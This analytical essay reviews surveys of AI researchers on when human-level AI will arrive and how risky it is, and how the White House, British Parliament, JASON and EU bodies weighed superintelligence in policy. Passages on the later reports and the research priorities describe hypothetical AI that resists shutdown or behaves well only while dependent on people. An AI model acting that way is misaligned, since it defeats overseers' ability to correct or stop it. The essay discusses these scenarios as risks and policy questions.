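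Smaller changes to the questions also affected the answers. Some respondents named the year by which the probability of human-level AI would reach 50%, while others gave the probability for a fixed number of years ahead. Someone who answers "2046" to the first question should answer "50%" if asked about 2046, but people who named years expected human-level AI sooner. Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in 2019, though they warned that it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of factors they had tested.

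Even the method of combining forecasts could shift a date by years. Grace's team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Zhang's team took the median of the numbers that define the curves, which gives extreme answers less influence. Applied to the same 2016 survey, Grace's method gives 2025 as the year by which AI would probably beat professional testers at all Atari games, and Zhang's gives 2033. For AI writing a bestselling novel, the dates are 2049 and 2059.

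The forecast date for human-level AI was 2060 in the 2019 survey and 2058 in the 2016 survey, as recalculated by Zhang's team using its own method. The 2019 survey used an easier definition, which required machines to outperform the typical paid worker at only 90% of economically relevant tasks. The team could match the answers of 49 people across the two surveys. Under the old definition, their forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people this could be chance.

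### How good or bad the outcome would be

Three of the surveys asked respondents to suppose that high-level machine intelligence exists and divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The answers are therefore not forecasts of extinction by any particular date. Müller and Bostrom called the worst option "existential catastrophe", while the later surveys described it as extremely bad and gave human extinction as an example.

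| Effect on humanity | Müller and Bostrom, all respondents (mean) | Müller and Bostrom, most-cited authors (mean) | Grace and colleagues, 2016 (median) | Zhang and colleagues, 2019 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 24% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| On balance good | 28% | 40% | 25% | 27% |
| More or less neutral | 17% | 19% | 20% | 16% |
| On balance bad | 13% | 13% | 10% | 10% |
| Extremely bad | 18% | 8% | 5% | 2% |

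Most of the apparent drop in researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe, from 18% to 2% in seven years, could come from comparing means with medians. If five researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 1%, 1%, 5%, 5% and 70%, their median is 5% but their mean is over 16%. Real answers were about as lopsided when Grace's team repeated the survey in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 answers to one question about extinction or permanent disempowerment had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

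In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the mean probability given to existential catastrophe varied widely between groups. People from the philosophy and general-AI conferences gave it 18% and 24%. The Greek researchers and the most-cited authors, who mostly did technical work in ordinary AI, gave it 6% and 8%. These last two figures are low compared with the headline figure, but 8% is still a higher risk of catastrophe than most engineers would accept in a bridge.

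### Whether safety research deserved more effort

Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than improving its abilities. Forty-eight per cent of respondents wanted it prioritised more, and 12% wanted it prioritised less. They also read an excerpt of Russell's argument about machines that pursue badly specified objectives. Seventy per cent thought it pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63% thought working on that problem now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. About 8% thought it was more valuable.

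These answers are consistent if many researchers thought the problem was real but not yet urgent. Half the respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong, and fewer than a third thought it probably right. AI Impacts, the project to which Grace belonged, therefore overstated the findings when it read the survey as showing "broad support" for both the premises and the conclusions of AI safety arguments.

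By 2019, the share of researchers who wanted safety to have more priority had risen 20 points since 2016, to 68%. But Zhang's team had changed the definition of safety after consulting safety researchers. The 2016 description included long-term existential risk among its examples, while the new one covered making systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at doing what their operators intend. An engineer who only wanted self-driving cars to brake more reliably could easily agree that such work deserved more priority. Some of the rise may be a change of opinion, but the survey results don't show how much.

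Zhang and colleagues also asked which problems companies and governments should manage carefully over the next ten years. Researchers gave their highest scores to bias in criminal justice, the safety of autonomous vehicles, failures of critical AI systems, data privacy and mass surveillance. They rated value alignment lower than the American public did, and gave competition between the United States and China 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with the public's 2.5. The team suspected that some researchers took this danger seriously but doubted that companies and governments could manage it.

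The same researchers differed sharply from the public on whom they trusted to shape AI in the public interest. Those working in the United States gave the American military 0.7 out of 3, while the public gave it 1.6. They trusted scientific associations most, and ranked the European Union and the United Nations above any military. Fifty-eight per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics, so their objection was mostly to particular uses. Thirty-one per cent of the sample said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons.

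### Etzioni against Dafoe and Russell

Etzioni's poll quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" None of the fellows chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. One fellow commented, "Centuries most likely. But not never." In September 2016 Etzioni published the results in an article arguing that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reported that he treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, which covered the answers of 92% of the fellows.

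The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had drawn a conclusion about danger from a question about dates. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, so Etzioni had counted him among the experts who saw no threat. Bostrom also thought the dates in his own survey were probably too early. Dafoe and Russell added that more than half of the most-cited authors in that survey had given at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad.

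Both sets of figures can be accurate. In Etzioni's March 2016 poll, "more than 25 years" meant after March 2041. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey had given even odds of human-level AI by 2050, and only a 50% chance that machines would greatly surpass people within 30 years after that. Someone with those views would have chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll. If they also saw a 20% chance of a bad outcome, they would belong to both Etzioni's 92% and Dafoe and Russell's worried majority. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, published by the World Economic Forum in 2014, combined these views. It predicted that human-level AI would come later than most AI scientists expected, but argued that research should begin because making it safe would take decades.

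Dafoe and Russell were right to object to the headline, because an expert's forecast of when superintelligence will arrive doesn't show that the expert sees no danger. But their own evidence was thin. Only 29 people answered the survey in which a majority were worried, and an outcome can be "on balance bad" without being close to extinction. Etzioni had a larger sample of eminent researchers, a quarter of whom thought superintelligence would never arrive.

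In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work but maintained that scientists should judge the risk by data.

### Who did not answer

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, refused to fill in Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire because he thought it was biased and that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. If others declined for the same reason, the survey would overstate how soon researchers expected human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom also told the most-cited authors in the invitation that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, whose subtitle includes the word "dangers". They later pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. Two of these came from the most-cited group and gave earlier dates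 than that group's average. This is the opposite of what Dreyfus's case suggests, but two people are too few to prove much.

Grace and colleagues took more care and left the survey's subject out of their invitation. They compared respondents with a random sample of non-respondents. The non-respondents averaged 11.1 years in the field, against 8.6 for respondents, and about 4,500 citations, against 2,700. They call these differences small, which understates the gap in citations. Among respondents, however, neither seniority nor citations predicted when they expected human-level AI, so including the non-respondents may not have changed the forecasts much.

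A low response rate still leaves much uncertain. If 21% of people reply and 48% of those want more safety research, the share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from about 10% to 89%. Neither extreme is likely, but people who choose to take part can hold very different opinions from those who do not. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reported that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave an average probability of 50.5% for extinction or disempowerment, about three times the mean among researchers in 2023. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 survey's results may also have been skewed towards alarm.

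### The forecasts and what happened

Grace and colleagues acknowledged that people who build AI systems may have no special skill at predicting AI progress. They cited a long study of political forecasting in which experts did worse than crude extrapolation. They hoped AI forecasts would be more accurate because many technologies have improved at a steady rate, and because the average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than a single one. However, averaging only reduces errors that differ from one forecaster to another, so it would not correct a mistake they all made.

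Technical knowledge does not easily explain some of the answers. Researchers whose first degrees were from Asia expected machines to be able to do every task in 30 years, while those whose first degrees were from North America expected it in 74. Respondents also thought their own work would be among the last to be automated. Depending on where they had studied, they expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers in 10 to 13 years and AI researchers in 80 to 124.

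In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found that researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 25 years sooner than those surveyed in 2016 had, and to succeed in the Putnam, a hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, 29 years sooner. But the forecast date for human-level AI hardly changed, and the team found no significant correlation between individuals' forecasts of milestones and of human-level AI. Researchers do not seem to have based their forecasts of human-level AI on their forecasts of the milestones.

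The milestone forecasts from 2016 looked, if anything, slightly optimistic about progress up to January 2022. They implied that about four milestones would be reached by then, and two were, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Programs beat top poker players in 2019 and the human benchmark on Atari games in 2020, both sooner than the 2016 respondents expected.

AI then improved at mathematics far faster than the researchers surveyed in 2016 had predicted. They had given even odds that AI would match the best Putnam contestants by 2050 and routinely prove publishable new theorems by 2059. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open problem about the limits of efficient computation, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *The Mathocalypse*. The theorem milestone also required AI to come up with the theorems itself,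 whereas this conjecture had been posed by people. Still, AI was proving results of the required standard more than thirty years ahead of the forecast.

The survey's forecast of when AI would replace AI researchers also looks too far off. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. Helping researchers falls short of replacing them, but AI was providing this help only ten years after the survey.

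Machines could not yet do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid robot, the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, November 2026). The 2016 respondents had given human-level AI a 10% chance by 2025, so its absence is not evidence against their forecast.

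Forecasters have done better when predicting precise measures over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast of scores on tests related to AI research was mostly accurate.

When Grace's team surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, the forecast date for machines doing every task moved earlier, to 2047. The date for every job was 2116, so the two answers still contradicted each other. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The 2016 survey had asked only about the priority of safety research, so the two results do not show a trend, but slowing the field is a much bigger demand than funding more research on its risks.

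## Why official reports gave superintelligence little weight

White House officials read these surveys. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the National Science and Technology Council in October 2016, described the fear of superintelligence, named human extinction as the worst outcome, and advised the government to let this fear have little effect on policy. Two committees of the British Parliament, a group of scientists advising the Pentagon and several European bodies came to similar conclusions between 2016 and 2019. Most of them gave the matter only a sentence or two, while the council gave an argument for its conclusion.

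### The White House argument

The council spent about a page on superintelligence. It wrote that some people predict an intelligence explosion, in which machines "race far ahead of humans in intelligence". If computers also controlled many critical systems, it said, people might end up "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". The council called this a dystopian vision and contrasted it with a more positive one, "held by many researchers", in which machines work safely as people's assistants, trainers and teammates. It added in a footnote that an intelligence explosion might not be possible, and that machine intelligence could keep growing gradually after it passed the human level.

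The advice that follows has four parts:

1. General AI is at least decades away.
2. In the near to medium term, the government should adopt "almost exactly the same" policies whether or not the fears are justified.
3. The best way to build the capacity to deal with speculative risks is to attack the security, privacy and safety problems that already exist, while investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.
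4. Long-term concerns should therefore have "little impact on current policy".

The council argued that, for the time being, the probability of danger from superintelligence hardly mattered to policy, because the same policies would be right whether or not the danger was real. If that was true in 2016, officials could act without first deciding whether Bostrom or his critics were right.

The reasoning still depends on general AI being far off. If it were five years away, a government that feared extinction would be unlikely to act the same way as one that did not. Even if general AI is distant, governments would need to start preparing now if the preparations take just as long. The council estimated when general AI might arrive, but not how long the preparations would take.

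### "Very unlikely" within twenty years

The National Science and Technology Council's report opens with a letter from John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer. They wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match or surpass people in broad intelligence in the 20 years to October 2036. In the main text, the council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades".

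The council undercut that sentence in its own footnote, which put expert estimates for the arrival of general AI anywhere from 2030 to centuries away. There was no consensus, and since 2030 was only fourteen years off, some experts evidently expected general AI within the period for which Holdren and Smith called it very unlikely.

Sixteen pages later, the council cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which the median respondent gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. A straight line between those estimates gives about 40% by 2036, which few people would call very unlikely.

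The council could have defended its position by pointing out that Müller and Bostrom's definition of human-level AI was easier to meet than its own, and that many of their respondents had come from conferences on general AI. But it did not mention the easier definition, described the survey as being about "human-level General AI", and said only that such predictions were highly uncertain. That uncertainty was a reason to take both early and late dates seriously, but the cover letter all but ruled out the early ones.

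The better support for the forecast came from history. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, and it took forty. In a footnote, the council also cited a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which had put general AI within the next 20 years. Sceptics of such predictions had mostly been right up to then. But the same footnote cites another review, which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were "rarely better than coin-flips". That finding applies equally to a sceptic's 20-year forecast.

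The forecast has not yet failed, since its twenty years are only half over, but "very unlikely" is no longer a reasonable description of the ten years that remain. One of the council's reasons was that each narrow problem needed its own methods, which made it "infeasible" to turn a single narrow solution into general intelligence. That reason has failed, because language models, which start from the single task of predicting the next word, came much closer to doing this than the council expected. The self-improvement that the council said "some" forecasters expected has also begun in a limited form, judging by METR's November 2026 estimate that AI's help with research caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic.

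### Where the two policies part

Researchers told the National Science and Technology Council that major advances in computer science had taken 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to industrial maturity. The council used this to argue for steady funding of AI research, but it applies equally to methods for keeping AI under control. If general AI might arrive in 2036, researchers would have to devise those methods by about 2021 for them to be mature in time, or by 2041 if it arrives in 2056. A government would fund such research at once if it gave the early date even a modest chance, and not at all if it was sure that the fears were groundless.

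The council avoided this problem by including research on longer-term capabilities, and on how to manage them, in the policy that both governments were supposed to share. That was sensible, but it meant the shared policy already contained a precaution against general AI. The remaining question was how large that precaution should be, which depends on how likely and how near the danger is. The council reported that the US government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, but it did not suggest how much should go to long-term risks.

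A government that dismissed superintelligence and one that worried about it would also disagree about how fast AI should advance. The council wanted more public and private money for AI research, partly to bring "faster progress on AI". Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, said his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. Faster progress is nearly all gain if superintelligence is a fantasy, but if it is a real danger and safe methods take 15 years to mature, bringing general AI forward from 2050 to 2045 removes five of the years available for preparing. A worried government might still have increased the budget, since the same money can pay for safety research, but it would have attached different conditions.

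Waiting can be reasonable if a warning will come in time, and here the council did more than its critics usually allow. It recommended that officials track milestones in AI and report on them regularly to senior leaders, that they watch progress in other countries, and that companies tell the government when a milestone was likely to be reached soon. Researchers at its workshops had suggested what to look for:

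- One system that handles many loosely defined tasks, such as a robot as good as a person at all routine housework.
- One method that does the work of several separate ones.
- Transfer learning, where a model that has learned to translate English into Spanish can then learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write Russian poetry, much more quickly.

Single language models later handled translation, summarising and question answering, which had required separate programs, and they applied what they learned from one language or task to others. The third sign, a robot that can do housework, has not appeared. An official using the council's list in 2026 could report that AI has passed two of the three signs, but would find no recommendation on what to do next, because the council did not tie any action to a milestone.

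A warning also has to come early enough to leave time for preparation. If a milestone gives five years' notice and the preparations take fifteen, a government that waits for the milestone starts ten years too late. In an interview that autumn, Obama assumed that later generations would see general AI coming and "figure it out", which would require them to have more years of notice than the preparations take.

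The council also warned that, although most basic research was still open in 2016, competition might make companies more secretive and progress harder to follow. This has partly come true. METR could study Anthropic's acceleration only because the company gave it internal data, and Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

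### Present problems as practice for later ones

The council's most persuasive argument is that work on existing risks builds capacity to handle larger ones. Engineers in 2016 could not explain why their models worked or predict when they would fail, and methods for inspecting and testing a model that labels photographs may help with a far more capable one. Institutions also gain experience, since an agency that has investigated a hundred self-driving car crashes will have staff who know how to read a system's records and question its makers.

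But some lessons do not carry over. Suppose a bank requires an employee to approve each decision its lending program makes. This works at fifty decisions a day but fails at a million, when the employee can only click "approve". Work on privacy can prevent a great deal of harm without teaching anyone how to stop a system that resists being switched off. The machine Bostrom feared would behave well for as long as it depended on people, so there would be no small failures to learn from. The claim is therefore true of many AI risks, but it is least reliable for superintelligence, the risk the council was using it to set aside.

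### Hibbard's objection and MIRI's welcome

Bill Hibbard, who had argued in a 2002 book that the public should control the development of superintelligent machines, thought the council had underestimated AI's impact. The report's summary compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing, attributing the comparison to "many". In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) instead compared AI to the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew the impact would be greater than they had said but did not want to alarm people.

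His reason was that minds have a physical basis, so engineers would eventually build brains as good as human ones and then better ones. He expected inequality rather than anything like the *Terminator* films. Machines would vary in intelligence as much as buildings vary in size, and the rich would buy the most intelligent ones. Since intelligence would also bring wealth, the gap would keep growing until ordinary people could no longer follow the discussions in which the most intelligent minds decided policy.

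The physical argument shows that such machines are possible, which the council had not denied, but not when they might be built. Hibbard's proposals are the more damaging part of his criticism. The council had recommended transparency for AI that state and local governments used with federal money. Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system, including private ones. He answered the objection that openness would help criminals build dangerous AI by pointing out that Volkswagen had hidden its cheating on emissions tests in software that was a trade secret. He also wanted the government to detect and analyse powerful AI systems around the world, as it already did with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A government would have little reason to build such a programme for a technology comparable to the mobile phone. The programme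 makes sense only if the fears are at least partly justified, so the two governments would differ on it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which took the danger of superintelligence as seriously as anyone, called the council's report "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, published eight days later. MIRI quoted the whole passage, including the advice that long-term concerns should have little impact, and highlighted the recommendation to invest in research on longer-term capabilities. It also noted that the council had cited MIRI's own paper reviewing 95 predictions about AI.

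The critics' preferred remedies help explain their different reactions. MIRI worked on technical research, and one of its staff had asked the White House to have scientists trained to search for ways a system could fail. The council's list of policies was a good start for someone who saw research as the main remedy, but it left out nearly everything Hibbard wanted, since his remedy was public control. Whether the right policies are "almost exactly the same" therefore depends on the remedy as well as the date.

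### The "Terminator" question in the House of Commons

British MPs had heard both sides of the dispute five months earlier, at a hearing of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 24 May 2016. The Labour MP Graham Stringer half apologised before asking what he called the "Terminator" question: whether there was any danger, "even in the middle distance", of AI getting out of control as Skynet does in the film.

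Rob Buckingham, who directed a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, said that superintelligence was a very long way off and that science fiction distracted people from the effects on jobs and growth. Nick Jennings, who represented a Royal Society working group on machine learning, said that "no one in this room would be troubled by that during their lifetime". When Stringer pointed out that the witnesses were not ruling it out, Philip Nelson of Research Councils UK replied that if people used the technology well and regulated it properly, "those scenarios are headed off right away". Nelson suggested that work on present risks would be enough, whereas the White House council claimed only that such work builds capacity for later ones.

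Later in the same session, Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that the average expert in several surveys gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of arriving in the 2020s. He acknowledged that people who choose to work on AI may be optimists. Many of those present could expect to be alive at the 50% date.

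Jennings and Cotton-Barratt did not strictly contradict each other, because they were answering different questions. Stringer had asked Jennings about a weapons system that becomes conscious and turns on people, while the chair, Nicola Blackwood, asked Cotton-Barratt about machines able to handle complex problems in general. A scientist could reject the Skynet scenario and still expect human-level AI by 2050. But the film made the subject easy to dismiss, and none of the MPs asked the witnesses to reconcile Jennings's assurance of safety for a lifetime with Cotton-Barratt's 10% chance in the next decade or so.

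Blackwood also asked whether it was too early for research on checking what learning systems do. Cotton-Barratt said that for most technologies it would be, because safety research gets easier once there is something to study. He made an exception for AI because its effects could be so extreme. He advised legislators not to try to settle the long-term questions yet. Since early arrangements tend to last, he wanted rules for existing systems that would still work if those systems became radically more capable. For example, a law that holds the person behind the wheel responsible for a self-driving car works only while that person can take over, so it would fail for cars with no steering wheel. His advice improves on the White House position because governments would still deal mostly with present problems, but would use the long-term possibility to choose between solutions.

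The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published its report on 12 October 2016, the same day as the White House council's. The MPs quoted the warning by Hawking, Russell and two colleagues that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "potentially our worst mistake ever". They noted that experts disagreed about when general AI would come and whether it was possible, but did not pursue the question. The main ethical issues they listed were verification, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety. They also mentioned a "kill switch" that DeepMind was developing with Oxford researchers, to let people interrupt a system without the system learning to prevent it. The switch directly addressed the fear of losing control, but the MPs treated it as another way of checking that software works as intended.

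The MPs thought it "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations for this nascent field", but they wanted a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science. Its tasks would include advising the government on any regulation needed to set "limits to [AI's] progression". The White House council had proposed no body with that task. The Oxford and Cambridge institutes that studied existential risk had suggested a similar body, modelled on the inquiry into the ethics of IVF that Mary Warnock led in the early 1980s. The MPs adopted much of the institutes' proposal but not their main reason for it, and did not explain why a limit might be necessary.

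### The Lords and "mundane" risks

*AI in the UK* (2018), by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, drew on more evidence than the MPs had, with 223 written submissions and 57 witnesses. It concluded that many of the hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". It discussed superintelligent machines and a world without work, but described the real opportunities and risks as "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". These included prejudice built into automated decisions, a few companies' control of data, and workers who would need retraining.

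This conclusion followed partly from how the peers defined their subject. They said that "artificial intelligence" in their report would mean narrow AI unless they specified otherwise, because narrow systems had made the progress and would probably have the greatest effect on people's lives. On general AI, they wrote that there had been "little to no progress", citing a single written submission from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. This scope was reasonable for a committee advising on hospitals, schools and data, but it left out general AI almost entirely, so the inquiry collected little evidence on whether general AI is dangerous.

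The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence had some historical reason for caution. It recalled that in 1973 Sir James Lighthill, in a review for the Science Research Council, had doubted that general-purpose AI was achievable in the twentieth century. He was right, though many enthusiasts had expected otherwise. The committee also cited research suggesting that later accounts had exaggerated how wild the early predictions were, and that many computer scientists had made moderate ones. That research weakens the popular argument that experts always expect too much.

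The peers' timing was unlucky. Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, in June 2017, while the House was setting up the committee. OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018, two months after the peers reported little to no progress. Hardly anyone at the time recognised either as a step towards general AI. This is a further problem for any policy of waiting for a clear sign.

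The peers also called for a global summit to agree on norms for AI. When Britain hosted one at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the governments that attended declared that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm.

### JASON and the Pentagon

Defence officials approached general AI as something they might want to build. The Pentagon's research office requested JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). JASON is an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, mostly on defence. The office wrote in its instructions that robots worked well in tidy, predictable settings but badly in the open, uncertain ones that mattered to the military, and that "we must develop the science base" for general AI. It asked four questions about how far the science had progressed.

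JASON was asked whether researchers had made the breakthroughs needed for machines to acquire knowledge in a general way. It answered, "Generally speaking, no," because progress was still coming one field at a time. On reasoning and planning in open settings, it pointed to self-driving cars but denied that they contained elements of general intelligence. It also said that science did not understand social thinking well enough to design machines that people would trust. The last question, which referred to the 2015 open letter on AI, was whether anyone could verify that such systems would do what people wanted. JASON replied that methods for this were immature.

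That last answer is close to what the worried researchers were saying, yet the group dismissed their conclusion. "To most computer scientists," it wrote, the supposed existential threats from AI "seem at best uninformed". It cited no survey for this, and supported its view with the Stanford panel's statement that AI was no imminent threat. Most of the machine-learning researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2016 did think Russell's problem important, though most did not think it urgent. Russell had briefed the group on the prospects for general intelligence in July 2016, but the group noted that its speakers bore no responsibility for its findings.

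The group argued on technical grounds that the fears concerned general AI, a small research area, and that the rapid advances were happening elsewhere. It saw "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI", and thought deep learning might contribute to one only modestly. It also complained that the word "autonomy" misleads people. An autonomous weapon follows complicated rules in response to its sensors, which the group considered "not even a small step" towards a machine that sets its own goals. This is a fair point about the weapons of 2016, but it doesn't address Russell's example of a coffee-fetching robot that resists being switched off while pursuing a goal people gave it.

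An example in the same study shows how uncertain the boundary was. JASON described a picture of a person playing an accordion in the street with others nearby. Programs could already outline the people, estimate their poses and recognise that one of them was playing an instrument. They could not discuss whether a particular bystander was going to put money in the musician's tip bag, which seemed to need general intelligence. But JASON conceded that deep learning might manage it with enough data on human behaviour. Models that accept both pictures and text can now discuss such questions, largely through the approach JASON described.

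The group found that successes in AI keep shifting the boundary between existing AI and general AI. It quoted a 1997 *New York Times* article that said a computer victory over a human Go champion would show that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". When AlphaGo won, the group saw no breakthrough in general cognition, only neural networks combined with search and reinforcement learning. Shifting the boundary can be reasonable if people were wrong about what Go requires. But each success looks like ordinary engineering once engineers understand it, so no single success will ever count as evidence of general AI. A government that relies on milestones for warning therefore needs to decide in advance which ones it will accept as evidence.

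JASON recommended that the Pentagon keep a "modest" programme of research on general AI and put more into systems that assist people. It was advising on where research money would bring results, so a field that had made little progress deserved little money. That lack of progress is much weaker evidence about how large a danger the field would create if it succeeded.

### The European texts

In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, drafted a report on civil law rules for robots for its legal affairs committee. Her draft warned that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades, and that if people were unprepared, this could threaten their control over their own creation and perhaps the survival of the species. The resolution that Parliament adopted on 16 February 2017 left out the warnings about control and survival, and kept only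 the statement that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term.

The remaining text was mostly about liability, such as who pays when a robot that learns from experience injures somebody. Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, giving the most sophisticated robots legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against this idea in 2018, partly because it would let manufacturers escape responsibility. The resolution also included a model licence under which designers should build in kill switches. As in London, the text kept a measure against loss of control as good engineering practice but no longer included the argument for it.

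The European Commission's expert group on AI, which had 52 members from companies, universities and civil society, had the same disagreement in public. Its draft ethics guidelines of December 2018 included a passage on longer-term concerns, such as artificial consciousness and self-improving general AI. The group noted in the draft that the passage had been highly controversial among its members, who could not agree on how serious these concerns were, and asked the public for comments.

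In the final guidelines of April 2019, the group moved the examples to a footnote, noting that some people considered them genuine long-term concerns and many others thought them unrealistic. In the main text, it kept a more general argument that regular assessments were needed because the possible impact was high and the developments uncertain. The White House council had set the concern aside because it thought general AI was far off, whereas the European group treated its uncertainty as a reason to keep checking.

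Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, criticized the result in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. He wrote that he had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and that industry members had succeeded in removing the phrase. One of his red lines was AI that people can no longer understand and control. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four specific risks from their most advanced models, including loss of control.

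## AI accidents as an engineering problem

By 2016, researchers had restated much of the danger from AI in engineering terms, so officials could recommend tests and kill switches while setting superintelligence aside. In these terms, a machine that does harm because its designers gave it the wrong objective is a faulty product, whether it is a cleaning robot or a superintelligent system. Many AI researchers who found talk of extinction embarrassing were willing to work on faults of this kind.

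### The 2015 open letter

In the first days of January 2015, some 70 or 80 AI researchers, business leaders and specialists in economics, law and ethics met at a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers kept the press out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. The institute, which ran the event, later wrote that "essentially everyone" had signed an open letter by the end. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) announced the letter on 11 January, with more than 70 names. About a year later, over 8,000 people had signed it.

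The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is only a few paragraphs long. Its signatories wrote that AI's effect on society would probably grow, and that researchers should therefore try to make AI "robust and beneficial", meaning that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They mentioned danger only in the phrase "potential pitfalls".

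These words did not mention superintelligence, extinction, loss of control or a date for human-level AI, so people who disagreed about all four could sign, and did. The published list includes Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hawking and Musk, but also LeCun and Etzioni, who thought fears of an AI takeover were misplaced. Michael Wooldridge also signed, three years before the House of Lords cited his view that there had been little to no progress on general AI. A signature therefore showed that someone supported a kind of research, but showed almost nothing about how much they feared AI.

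The wording also made safety part of an AI researcher's job. The signatories noted that AI research had mostly produced techniques that were "neutral with respect to purpose". If researchers are also responsible for a system's purpose, then a system that does something its owner never wanted is badly engineered, like a bridge that falls down. Researchers can worry about such failures without opposing AI, just as civil engineers can worry about collapse without opposing bridges.

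Some press coverage of the letter was more alarming than the letter itself. The subheading of CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* described the letter as a response to concerns about AI "developing beyond human control", a phrase the signatories had not used. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* complained that such coverage turned a complex technology into "a carnival sideshow". But the coverage had some basis, because a longer document attached to the letter did discuss machines that resist control.

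### Verification, validity, security and control

The attached document listed research problems. Its published version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), divided the technical work under four headings, which it used for both existing systems and very capable future ones.

| Heading | Question | Near-term problem | Long-term problem |
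|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | "Did I build the system right?" | Proving that a self-driving car's software meets its specification | Proving anything about a system that rewrites itself many times |
| Validity | "Did I build the right system?" | Writing a specification with no unwanted consequences | Giving a system values when nobody can write them all down |
| Security | Can outsiders manipulate it? | Detecting intrusions and malicious software | Building a "container" that holds a system with undesirable behaviour |
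| Control | "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" | Handing a vehicle back to its driver safely | Designing a system that does not resist shutdown |

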